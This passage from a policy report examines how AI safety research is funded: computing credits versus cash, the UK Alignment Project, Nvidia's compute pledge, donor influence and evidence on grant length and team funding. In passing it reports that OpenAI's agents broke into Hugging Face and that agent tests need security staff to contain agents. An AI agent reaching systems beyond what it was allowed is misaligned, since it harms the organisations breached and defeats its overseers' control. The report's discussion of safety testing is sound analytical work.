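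Billing is also awkward because universities prefer to approve a fixed purchase from a known supplier, while model companies charge by the token. A badly written agent can run up a large bill overnight, and the applicant may have written the budget a year before the model existed. Overhead makes the shortfall worse. At a rate of 55 per cent, the $124,000 of computing in the agent evaluation described earlier would cost the grant about $192,000.

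Machine time doesn't help with closed models, so many computing programmes pay for studies of open-weight models, and researchers need other funding to test the products people use. Model companies cover some of that cost with free credits, and OpenAI and Anthropic both run access programmes for outside researchers. But a team using free credits to test a company's safeguards would depend on that company for every run.

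A funder could instead open one account with each major model company and give its grantees token budgets from it. The funder could set spending limits, negotiate a discount and pay the bills directly rather than through a university. It could also ask for permissions that a single laboratory would struggle to get. Companies' terms often forbid users from trying to get around a model's safeguards, but some safety researchers need to do this, and a company that notices may close the account.

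The form of funding should depend on the experiment. Machine time suits the training experiment, which needs 64 GPUs at once for about a month and runs the same code throughout. The agent evaluation mostly needs money for tokens. Researchers on the interpretability study want four GPUs available whenever they work, so renting machines is better than queueing at the public facility, unless it offers interactive sessions. All three projects need cash for salaries.

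### The Alignment Project's mixed package

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, offers both cash and computing through its Alignment Project. The project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under human control. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and grantees may also receive cloud credits, credits for commercial models and help from AISI's researchers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides computing, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and private investors may back projects with commercial potential.

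In *How to apply*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) promises a mix of cash, computing and advice that depends on the project's length, its technical needs and the kind of organisation applying. This is sensible because the programme supports teams that train models as well as mathematicians who may need no GPUs. It also lets AISI give grantees credits without making them spend less on staff.

The project opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and made 60 awards. About one in 13 applicants received an award, compared with about 60% of those invited to submit a full proposal.

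Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and AISI then invited 101 full proposals. This saved a great deal of work. If a full proposal takes one person two weeks, 800 of them would have taken about 32 years of working time, compared with four for the 101. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to improve its plan and budget with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by AISI. This help is especially useful to an economist who has never designed an AI experiment. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment, so sponsors could not approve projects they had helped to write.

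The first stage was probably the weak point, because AISI's timetable left one week between the deadline on 10 September and the first results. If AISI kept to it, reviewers had to sort through 160 applications per working day, which favours ideas that are easy to recognise. AISI planned to make its final decisions by 19 November and announced the awards the following February, although it may have told the successful teams earlier.

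If £27 million were divided equally among the 60 projects, each would get £450,000. The three person-years in the training experiment would cost about £336,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its donation. An average award would fall slightly short of paying for both the staff and the 69,000 GPU-hours. If credits covered the GPU-hours, the award could pay for the staff, with some money left for travel and storage.

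The payment terms are harder on small organisations. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones. A non-profit spending £37,500 a month would need £75,000 of its own to cover a two-month delay between paying its staff and receiving the money. A university can cover that, but a new research group may not be able to. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. It would do better to offer an advance routinely to groups without reserves, since many of the independent teams eligible for the programme have none. Credits also help, because the researcher doesn't have to pay the cloud bill and reclaim it later.

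AISI's Challenge Fund, which covers a wider range of safety and security questions, offered a simpler package. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, awards ranged from £50,000 to £200,000 and included computing only in some cases. A project could begin about three months after its first application, with up to four weeks for the first review, two for a full proposal, four for a decision and two to start after signing. The larger Alignment Project planned a similar pace, so adding credits and expert advice need not make a programme much slower.

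In February 2026 AISI said that applications for another round would open that summer, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* repeated the promise. The project's website later said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Teams with a proposal ready for the summer had nowhere to send it. The delay particularly hurts applicants who want a package of salaries, credits and advice, because they cannot easily assemble one from separate sources.

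### Nvidia's pledge of computing without salaries

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It plans to provide $50 million a year for five years, through cloud companies that host its chips in the UK. Most of the computing is for the wider research community. The rest will support research at Imperial College London and two new laboratories: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London.

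*NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the support as capacity rather than grant payments, and the announcement includes no money for salaries. Each year's computing is still worth more than the whole Alignment Project, whose £27 million is about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate.

At the staffing ratios in the worked budgets, using $50 million of computing a year would take roughly 400 to 600 people. Each dollar of computing came with about $1.20 of staff costs in the agent evaluation and $1.85 in the training experiment, so salaries would total $60 million to $93 million a year. Very large training runs need far fewer people per GPU-hour. Even if Nvidia intends otherwise, the computing will therefore tend to go to large runs and to groups that already have staff, unless someone else pays for new posts.

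The British government could make Nvidia's pledge much more useful by also paying for salaries. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the donation would help make future AI safe and secure, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, but neither he nor Nvidia announced matching funds. Even a modest scheme would help if it paid for engineers to work with several groups and get small teams started on an unfamiliar cloud.

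Much of the pledge is still unsettled. Nvidia has yet to agree on the cloud providers, the technical design and the commercial terms. Its announcement does not name a body to choose the projects. It also lists the value, timing and delivery of the computing among its forward-looking statements, which may turn out differently. This is standard legal caution, but it gives a university little to plan on. A week later, Imperial had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) in the college's student newspaper.

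Nvidia has promised a value in dollars, so the amount of computing it provides depends on the hourly price. At $3.50 an hour, $50 million buys 14.3 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 1,630 H100s running continuously. At the $2.35 that one-year contracts cost in March 2026, it buys 21.3 million. If the providers value the same machines at $6 an hour, it buys only 8.3 million. Before the British government builds a programme around this donation, it should ask Nvidia for a minimum number of hours on a named chip each year, and for notice if the company intends to stop.

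The pledge also limits what people can study. A team working on agents qualifies, but a team studying how a flaw develops in an ordinary language model may have to argue that its work is relevant. Some of the research will use Nvidia's security software, OpenShell, and its Sentry design. Testing those products could be valuable, but Nvidia should not decide which results researchers publish.

### What donors can influence

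OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and nearly half of the £12 million the project added after its launch. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. The dates are consistent with this. Applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced the grant, and AISI had planned to finish choosing projects in November.

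In its statement, OpenAI is still describing its own conduct, and AISI's rules leave room for influence. Each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria and set different terms for the grants it finances. Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS also support the project. Outsiders have no good way to check whether funders influenced decisions, but in a future round AISI could easily publish which funders scored which proposals and whether any of them changed a decision.

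Donors can also affect a field without influencing a selection panel. OpenAI argues that companies are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that independent researchers are especially valuable for conceptual and exploratory work. This partly reflects who has the machines. But if public funders adopt the same division of labour, outsiders will have fewer chances to test the companies' systems. The Alignment Project was already seeking mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists before OpenAI joined, so OpenAI's money does not explain that choice.

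Advisers can also have a stake in funding decisions. The AI Security Institute lists Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, on the project's advisory board, and LawZero won one of the 60 awards. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and Bengio may have had no part in that decision. In a field this small, a funder will often have to choose between experts connected to the applicants and reviewers who know less about the subject. It can address this by publishing who withdrew from each decision.

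There is more evidence about how credits affect researchers' choice of models, but it is limited. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging industry credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model, after allowing for field, year, industry co-authors and source of funding. About half of this difference disappeared when they also accounted for model size, because researchers with credits tended to use larger models. Among papers with known author countries, the difference was only 1.1 points and not statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits.

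Some of the association is also nearly automatic, because a researcher with OpenAI credits will naturally use OpenAI's models, most of which are closed. AWS credits are less restrictive because researchers can use them to run downloaded models, and the paper suggests comparing the two kinds to see whether credits affect the choice of model. The paper discloses that its authors received OpenAI credits for the study, along with funding from Microsoft and Open Philanthropy.

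Hardware donations and supercomputer time were associated with 1.1 points more open-weight use, but that difference also became statistically unclear after adjusting for model size. The association with modifying or building on a model stayed at 1.1 points after the adjustment. These effects are small, and safety researchers' need to see inside a model is a stronger reason not to rely on credits for closed models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan recommend that public funders who use credits also provide access to open-weight models or computing that lets researchers choose their model.

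Private philanthropy also depends partly on AI companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the funder's next round of funding depends on AI companies listing their shares. A fall in those companies' value could therefore shrink the budget for checking their work, even if no donor asks for a favourable result.

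A public body can accept company money and still limit the company's power over research by putting donations into a common fund, keeping donors off the panels, and using public money to pay for any test of a donor's own products. Credits need more care, because a provider can see how customers use its service and may be able to close their accounts. Where a company's credits are the only affordable way to study its models, the funder should get a written promise that the company will not withdraw them because of what the researchers find. Grantees should disclose the credits in their papers, just as they would a grant from the company.

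## Setting the length of a grant

The typical grant at a large American research university is worth $300,000 and lasts three years, according to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023). Grants longer than six years are exceptionally rare. A safety team with a three-year grant has to plan its hiring, software and next application around the end date, whether the support comes as cash, computing credits or machine time.

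### What a longer grant pays for

A group with five years of funding can offer an engineer a five-year contract. The group still can't match a company's salary, but the contract gives the engineer one less reason to leave.

Longer grants also mean fewer applications. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation's funding rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. At 19 per cent, a researcher needs about five applications for each award. To cover ten years with two-year grants, the researcher needs five awards, or about 26 applications. If each application takes two weeks, that is a year of work. With five-year grants, the researcher would need only two awards, which would take about 11 applications and 21 weeks.

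A longer grant gives a team more time to use the software it builds. A team that spends a year building a tool to record models' internal activity has one year left to use it under a two-year grant, and four under a five-year grant. A longer grant also lets a team pursue a question that may produce no results for 18 months, because the team doesn't need results for its next application so soon.

### How a gap between grants loses staff

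The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most academic biomedical research, mainly through a grant called the R01, which usually lasts four or five years. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) looked only at R01s that the NIH renewed. In more than a fifth of cases, the new money arrived over 30 days late. The study used tax and payroll records to compare staff in laboratories whose money was late with staff whose funding continued without a break.

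In laboratories that depended on a single R01, a funding gap raised the share of people with no recorded work in the United States by 3 percentage points, or almost 40 per cent. Among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the additional people with no recorded US work had apparently left the country. These figures leave out people who moved to another American employer, so the laboratories may have lost more people than the figures show. Laboratories with several R01s had no such increase, presumably because they could pay people from another grant.

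Staff who stayed in American jobs after a gap in funding earned 20 per cent less than their peers. An AI engineer might well earn more by leaving, so a safety team could lose people faster than a biology laboratory does.

Short grants make gaps in funding hard to avoid. A successful NIH applicant typically waits 8 to 20 months between applying and receiving the money. To allow for a 20-month wait, a team with a three-year grant would have to apply in month 16, when it may have few results to show. The team also needs a funding round to apply to. Teams that the AI Security Institute funded through the Alignment Project could not count on one, because the second round, planned for summer 2026, did not open.

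Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One laboratory head told them about a technician who had started another job by the time the money was secure. A bridging fund must therefore promise the money before staff start looking elsewhere. For a team of three at $150,000 each a year, three months of pay costs $112,500.

### The Howard Hughes comparison

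The main evidence that longer and more forgiving support changes research comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, funds scientists instead of specific projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended mainly on NIH grants with stricter renewals. Most of the HHMI appointments were initially for five years. The first review was lenient, and anyone who failed a review received two more years of money to wind down.

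Because HHMI does not choose people at random, the three economists gave more weight to prize winners who were similar to HHMI's appointees on earlier major papers, NIH funding, career age and other measures. They dropped 49 people without a good match, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. This is good evidence that they were taking bigger risks, since talent alone would not explain more failures. They also changed research subjects more.

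The two groups' output was similar for the first three years and diverged only after four or five. An evaluation at the end of a three-year grant would have missed the effect.

The study is much weaker evidence about the effect of grant length alone. HHMI also gave its scientists more freedom, more detailed feedback and generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* points out that before their appointments they already averaged 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 per cent as the comparison group. Weighting can correct only for measured differences. If HHMI's judges were good at spotting scientists about to do their best work, some of the effect that the study attributes to the programme came from selection.

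Nintil also disputes that an R01 typically lasted three years. That figure pools grants going back to 1960, and by 2011 fewer than a tenth were that short. HHMI's advantage may have come more from the likelihood of renewal than from a longer first term, since HHMI ended only 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review.

HHMI's results may also not hold for less exceptional scientists. According to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute, a study of European Research Council grants found clear gains in output only among the top-ranked winners. A safety funder that gave every grantee five years of generous funding should expect smaller gains than HHMI's.

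### Later tests

Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length by asking 4,175 American professors to imagine a grant of random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and random length, from two to ten years. Each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more likely to choose riskier projects. Longer grants also made professors overall less likely to choose working faster, which is a drawback if safety results are urgent. Length had no effect on whether professors chose to make their work more accurate or reliable, so a funder that wants well-tested software should pay for the testing directly.

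Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 per cent moved the share of respondents choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year on the grant. The grants were hypothetical, and only about 3 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey, but the results still give some reason to be less enthusiastic about HHMI's model.

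Veugelers and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern, according to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025). Early-career winners of European Research Council grants took more risks than unsuccessful applicants, while established winners did not. Both findings can be right, because Veugelers and colleagues compared having a grant with not having one, whereas Myers and Tham varied the length of the grant. A first large grant may free a young researcher to take a risk, while extra years may mainly help people who will still have a job if the risk fails. Staff at independent safety groups rarely have that job security, so a guaranteed wind-down year might help them more than a later end date.

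Dividing a long programme into short renewable grants can also discourage risky work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 NIH R01 grant periods between 1980 and 2015. They found that the agency renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points depending on how they measured risk. The gap was larger for inexperienced investigators. Some risky work deserves to end, and the data cannot show which decisions were wrong, but a researcher who knows these odds has a reason to play safe from the first year.

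The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, already offers a more secure award called MIRA, which supports a laboratory's whole research programme, generally for five years. Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* explains that reviewers may raise or lower the budget at renewal but should not normally end the grant. NIGMS (2022) reported that 86.0 per cent of MIRA renewals succeeded, compared with 45.3 per cent of R01 renewals.

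In return, well-funded researchers accepted budgets that averaged 12 per cent less than their previous support from the institute. NIGMS reports that only 27 per cent of eligible established researchers applied over three years. This fits Myers and Tham's finding that professors value money far more than time. The award has nevertheless become the institute's main one. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports in its *Washington Update* that the award supported more than 70 per cent of the institute's comparable grant holders in 2025. It also reports that MIRA holders apply for fewer grants elsewhere in the NIH and that established MIRA holders publish more than matched R01 holders. The publishing difference may partly reflect who chose to apply.

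### The case for short grants

A five-year grant that started in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, would have run until late 2026. A team that kept to its original plan would have spent most of that time on outdated models. A funder that has committed its budget for five years also has less left to fund a new approach that emerges in year two.

Short grants also let a funder learn which projects are worth continuing. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to find breakthroughs is to start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early. The model assumes a fixed pool of projects, but Nintil objects that researchers who expect to be cut early will stop proposing work that needs time. The model is therefore a better guide for pilots, which should produce some results within months, than for a team trying to understand how deception develops during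 training.

The hardest objection to long grants is that many of their gains may come too late. In the HHMI study, the gains took four or five years to appear, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The foundation's own renewals are fairly short. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI. However, retaining staff helps a project from the first year, and it matters more when there is little time to train replacements.

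### Long salaries and short computing awards

A safety project goes out of date mainly in its choice of models and its computing plan. Its staff's skills last longer, so a funder can commit to salaries for five years and decide on computing once a year. For example, it could promise a team of three $450,000 a year in salaries and ask each autumn for a short computing plan based on the models then available. The yearly decision should cover only the amount and type of computing, because reviewing the whole project again would in effect turn the award into a one-year grant.

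Staged payments suit a new team whose costs are hard to predict. The funder approves the full amount at the start and releases part of it when the team meets a stated condition. Good conditions show that the team is ready, such as having hired an engineer or measured how fast its code runs. Like milestones, they should not depend on a positive result.

A midterm review lets a funder stop poor work without suddenly ending people's jobs. Suppose a funder supports 20 teams of three and reviews them at the end of year three. If it stops three teams, close to HHMI's rate at the first review, and pays each for a fourth year, the wind-down salaries cost $1.35 million. That is 3 per cent of the $45 million needed to pay all 20 teams for five years. The staff can finish papers, pass on their software and look for work while they are still paid.

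The questions in the review matter as much as its date. HHMI's first reviewers cared more about whether scientists had taken on uncertain new projects than about what they had achieved. They read a short plan and five papers the scientist had chosen. The process took six weeks. A safety funder could ask a team to submit its five most useful results, including negative ones, and to say what work it had stopped because of them.

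Researchers also need the right to change direction. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH with three projects. Reviewers liked two, thought the third would fail and advised him to drop it. He put almost all his effort into the third and later shared a Nobel Prize for it, but he believed that failure would have ended his funding. A grant agreement can remove that threat by letting a team change its question after telling the funder, as long as the work still concerns safety. The funder should keep a veto over new work that could make dangerous capabilities easier to build.

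### A fixed sum or a fixed number of hours

A funder can promise five years of computing as a yearly sum of money or a yearly number of GPU-hours. At a starting price of $3.50 per GPU-hour, $350,000 a year buys a team 100,000 hours. The table shows what happens if the price then falls by 20 per cent a year.

| Year | Price per GPU-hour | Hours that $350,000 buys | Cost of 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
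| 1 | $3.50 | 100,000 | $350,000 |
| 2 | $2.80 | 125,000 | $280,000 |
| 3 | $2.24 | 156,000 | $224,000 |
| 4 | $1.79 | 195,000 | $179,000 |
| 5 | $1.43 | 244,000 | $143,000 |
| Total | | about 820,000 | about $1.18 million |

The fixed sum costs the funder $1.75 million over the five years. Promising 500,000 hours instead would save the funder about $570,000, but the team would get fewer hours. The extra hours from the fixed sum are often worth having, because a team that wants to keep studying good open-weight models may need to move to larger ones.

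Prices can also rise, as they did during 2026. If they rose by 10 per cent a year, the fixed sum would buy only 417,000 hours over the five years, while providing the promised 500,000 hours would cost $2.14 million. A sensible compromise is a fixed yearly sum with a guaranteed minimum of 60,000 hours a year. Even in year five, those hours would cost about $307,000, which the yearly sum would cover. A funder with its own machine can promise hours without tracking rental prices, though the machine may need replacing within the five years.

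### The Resolution grant

Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, works on rigorous methods for aligning AI. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that it was founded in June 2026 and announced its $160 million from Coefficient Giving the following month. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on both hiring success and computing needs.

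This arrangement suits a new organisation. In July nobody could know how many researchers Resolution would attract or how much computing they would use. The base, about two thirds of the total, lets Resolution offer jobs straight away at salaries well above academic ones. If hiring goes slowly, Coefficient Giving can keep money that would otherwise pay for unused computing. Resolution plans to spend its computing budget on model tokens and small and medium-sized experiments, with no large training runs, so its computing needs should grow roughly with its staff.

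A hiring condition could encourage Resolution to lower its hiring standards to get the money. The announcement gives neither the thresholds nor the length of the grant, so outsiders can't judge how strong that incentive is. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so its view of Resolution's progress is unusually important. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later.

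The whole process took six weeks from the first conversation, less than the shortest typical wait for an NIH grant. A public body could copy the split between base and conditional money at a much smaller scale, but keeping the conditional money available for several years would be harder.

### Why governments struggle to promise five years

The US Congress approves most research money one year at a time, and agencies generally may not commit money that Congress has not yet provided. An agency can either pay for a five-year grant in full from one year's budget, or pay for the first year and make the rest depend on future budgets.

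A programme with $50 million a year could start ten grants annually, each costing $1 million a year for five years. Once established, it would support 50 teams whether it paid for each grant in full at the start or year by year. If Congress then halved its budget, an agency that pays in full would start five new grants instead of ten, and existing teams would lose nothing. An agency that pays yearly would owe existing teams $40 million but have only $25 million, so it would have to cut projects already running.

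Paying grants in full at the start is safer for grantees, but the programme grows more slowly. It could start only ten teams in its first year, while yearly payments would let it start up to 50 but leave nothing for new teams until year six. An agency that switches to full payment has the same problem. In 2025 the White House pushed the NIH to pay more grants in full at the start, which left less money for new ones. The National Science Foundation also made about 20 per cent fewer new grants that year, although its total budget was steady. Allen and Taufer see this as part of a shift towards fewer, larger efforts.

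Long awards are still possible. *NIH funds more long term grants*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes an eight-year award at the NIH's neurology institute. But Congress often passes budgets late, and a team waiting for its next instalment may not know when the money will come.

Spending reviews set British departments' budgets for several years at a time. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. A five-year grant that starts in 2027 would run beyond both. A department can still sign it, but it would be committing money from a budget that no one has set yet. The government has promised ten-year funding to some research activities, so it can make exceptions when it considers stability important enough.

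Year-end rules cause problems even when the budget is agreed. The British financial year ends on 31 March, and departments can carry over only a limited amount of unspent money. If a team hires its engineer six months late, $75,000 of salary may go back to the Treasury even though the team still needs it. A programme manager with money left in February may be tempted to buy several years of cloud computing at once. If prices fall as in the example above, spending the whole $1.75 million at the first year's price would buy 500,000 hours, about 320,000 fewer than buying year by year. British rules also discourage paying before the money is needed, so the manager may not be able to buy in advance.

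A change of government can end plans that looked settled. In August 2024, a month after taking office, the British government dropped the planned Edinburgh supercomputer. In 2025, US agencies cut short thousands of research grants after a new administration took over. A wind-down clause protects staff better if the agency has already set aside the money for it.

Governments can also give several years' funding to an independent foundation, which can hold the money past the end of the budget year and release it in stages. Canada did this in 1997, when it set up the Canada Foundation for Innovation with C$800 million to pay for research equipment. Canada's auditor general later criticised such foundations for weak accountability to Parliament. A government that used one for AI safety would need to settle in advance who could inspect the foundation's decisions and how to recover unspent money.

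## Funding teams rather than single projects

A team grant pays for researchers, engineers and support staff under one award. A grant that pays only a professor and a student does little for a large experiment, even if it lasts five years. The training experiment described earlier takes three person-years, and much of that work is engineering that neither of them has trained for.

### The staff a large experiment needs

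Research engineers write and run the software behind an experiment. In the training experiment, an engineer divides the model among 64 GPUs, finds out why they run slowly and restarts the run when a machine fails. While training the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the training experiment would have only one or two. A laboratory using 2 million GPU-hours a year would have about 40, and each could leave dozens of GPUs idle until someone dealt with it.

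Data staff prepare the training text and check the models' outputs. If the planted flaw gets into the training text of the clean models, all six runs are worthless and about $184,000 of computing is wasted. The agent evaluation produces 36,000 transcripts, far more than anyone can read, so a person has to check a sample to see whether the model that marks failures does so correctly.

Agent tests also need security staff to stop the agents from reaching systems outside the test. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same staff control who can copy a deliberately flawed model, and a company is unlikely to lend a confidential model to a group without such staff.

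An ordinary grant is seldom large enough for this. A typical computing grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) provides $150,000 to $250,000 a year, according to the *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026* from Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software. One engineer costing $150,000 a year, including overheads, would use up all of the smaller sum and 60 per cent of the larger one.

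Students are much cheaper than engineers. In Britain, the minimum stipend and fee for a publicly funded doctoral student come to about £27,000 for 2026–27, so the same $150,000 would pay for four of them. A professor choosing between them will usually hire students and leave the engineering to them. Five professors could each pay for a fifth of an engineer, but few good engineers want a job made of five short contracts. A team grant can fund one proper post, with the engineer moving between projects.

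### Public salaries and company salaries

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised jobs for research engineers at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, much of it an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The US government's main pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 that year, almost the same as AISI's top salary when converted to dollars. Anthropic was advertising research engineering jobs in the United States at about $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. The bottom of Anthropic's range was about 60 per cent above the top of either public one.

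The pay gap is smaller for engineers who want to stay in London, where companies pay less than in San Francisco. But British universities find it harder to hire than AISI does, because their engineers often earn only £40,000 to £60,000.

A funder could pay more, if its rules allow it. Raising ten engineers' salaries from $195,000 to $315,000 would cost $1.2 million a year before payroll costs, the price of about 343,000 GPU-hours. A programme with millions of GPU-hours and nobody to use them would do well to spend the money on salaries instead of computing.

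Companies can also top up academic salaries. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes Britain's research councils, mentions this as one way for partners to support a university laboratory. It would be a poor arrangement for safety research, because an engineer might be testing a product made by the company that pays part of their salary.

### Who employs the team

The choice of employer affects pay, access to computing and how secure the jobs are.

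| Form | Employer | Control of computing | When the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | One university | The centre's director, or a public facility if the award is in hours | Fixed-term contracts end, but the professors keep their posts |
| Multi-university institute | Each member university | The lead university for shared resources, members for their own clusters | Groups return to separate grants, and shared staff are hardest to keep |
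| New independent laboratory | The laboratory itself | The laboratory, if it has cash to rent or buy | The laboratory closes unless it finds another funder |
| Government team | A ministry or agency | The government | Ministers can cut the team or give it other work |

A university centre is the easiest to start, because it has one employer and usually one leader. UKRI's *Turing AI Global Fellowships* offer an AI researcher based abroad up to £4.5 million over up to five years to move to Britain and build a team. The maximum award spread over five years is £900,000 a year, which would pay for about eight people at the salaries used here and leave nothing for computing. The team also depends heavily on its leader, who has already been willing to move countries and may do so again.

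### The Oxford and UCL laboratories

Joint laboratories can spread this risk over several professors. On 23 June 2026 the British government announced BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London (UCL), the two laboratories in Nvidia's pledge. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is providing up to £60 million over six years. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* says the laboratories will also receive computing worth tens of millions of pounds.

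The £60 million is a maximum. Each laboratory gets about £8 million at first, according to UKRI, and the rest depends on an assessment planned for autumn 2026. The terms come from UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a call that EPSRC wrote for a single £40 million laboratory before deciding to fund two. The call offered an 18-month research grant of up to £6 million, which covers 80 per cent of the cost, and the universities pay the other £1.5 million. It also offered a separate grant of up to £1.9 million for at least ten doctoral students.

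EPSRC allows the laboratories to hire research software engineers, data scientists and professional managers. It requires at least six full-time researchers to support the ten students, so that supervising them does not take up all of the postdocs' time.

The laboratories cannot use the first grant to buy any single item worth more than £25,000, which rules out a GPU server. Instead, the call promised the winner 3 million GPU-hours on the AI Research Resource in the first 18 months and 2 million a year in the longer term. Either rate is equivalent to about 230 GPUs running continuously. The government can interrupt this work for national priorities, but must give notice and help to reschedule it. The laboratories do not have to run their own machines, but they are limited to the chips and software the public facility has.

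The assessment comes awkwardly early. EPSRC asked for a full proposal for the next five years about six months after the first grant began, when a new laboratory may still be hiring. It aimed to decide by February 2027. On the original schedule, a laboratory that it turned down would still have money until the end of October, so staff would have about nine months to finish their work and find other jobs, which is more warning than most research staff get.

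BOLD's share is £30 million, according to Ntumba in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. BOLD combines five existing research groups at Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London, and the University of Oxford says it will tackle questions that no single professor's group could. The university's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) says BOLD aims to recruit 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students first. This target does not include engineers, though the five groups may already have some. If BOLD hires only the people it has announced, students will again do much of the engineering.

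Neither laboratory has an AI safety remit. EPSRC's only research priority was new fundamental AI that companies are not pursuing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* presented the call as a way to fix flaws such as hallucinations and unpredictable reasoning, which overlap with safety concerns. But BOLD is working on new training methods, AI that learns with people, and robots, while SOFAIR is developing open-source models that run on ordinary hardware.

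Some of this could help safety researchers, because BOLD plans to release its models and training software for outsiders to examine. But a cheaper way to train AI is mainly an advance in capability, and a very different kind of model might make today's interpretability tools useless. The £60 million should therefore not be counted as safety funding. EPSRC could make Nvidia's computing more useful for safety by making the next five years' money conditional on each laboratory setting up a safety team.

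Raia Hadsell, a vice president at Google DeepMind, chaired the panel for this call. She is well qualified to say which ideas companies are neglecting, but a safety programme should not let employees of AI companies help decide which academics get money to test the companies' models.

### The American institutes

NSF has funded National AI Research Institutes since 2020. Each institute typically brings together several universities and receives about $20 million over an initial five years, according to NSF (2023). In a later round, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, with contributions from Capital One and Intel. Most of the five apply AI to subjects such as materials, chemistry and teaching. An institute at Brown University that works on safer AI assistants is the closest to safety research.

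A $20 million award leaves each university with a modest budget when several share it. AI2ES, an institute led by the University of Oklahoma that studied trustworthy AI for weather forecasting, had seven universities. An equal share over five years would have been about $570,000 a year each, which would pay for fewer than four people at $150,000 each, even with nothing spent on computing. An institute of this kind is good at bringing experts together but less suited to a large training run, unless its members agree to put most of the engineers in one place.

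The NSF did not renew AI2ES in 2025, according to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026). The institute had a year to spend its remaining money, and its director said the collaboration between its seven universities would stop. The NSF did renew AI4OPT, which works on optimisation, with $20 million until 2031, and an AI and physics institute at MIT with nearly $25 million.

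Institutes do not usually close, however. The NSF's $100 million included new awards to three more institutes from the 2020 cohort. Newcomers face a bigger difficulty. Granted reports that no competition for new institutes is open, so a safety team with a good plan has nowhere to submit it.

Renewal decisions also come late. An institute can apply as late as October of its fifth year and may wait six months for an answer. If that year starts in October, a refusal in April leaves the staff about five months to find new jobs. An engineer with offers from companies will probably leave before the decision arrives.

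### Canada's small awards

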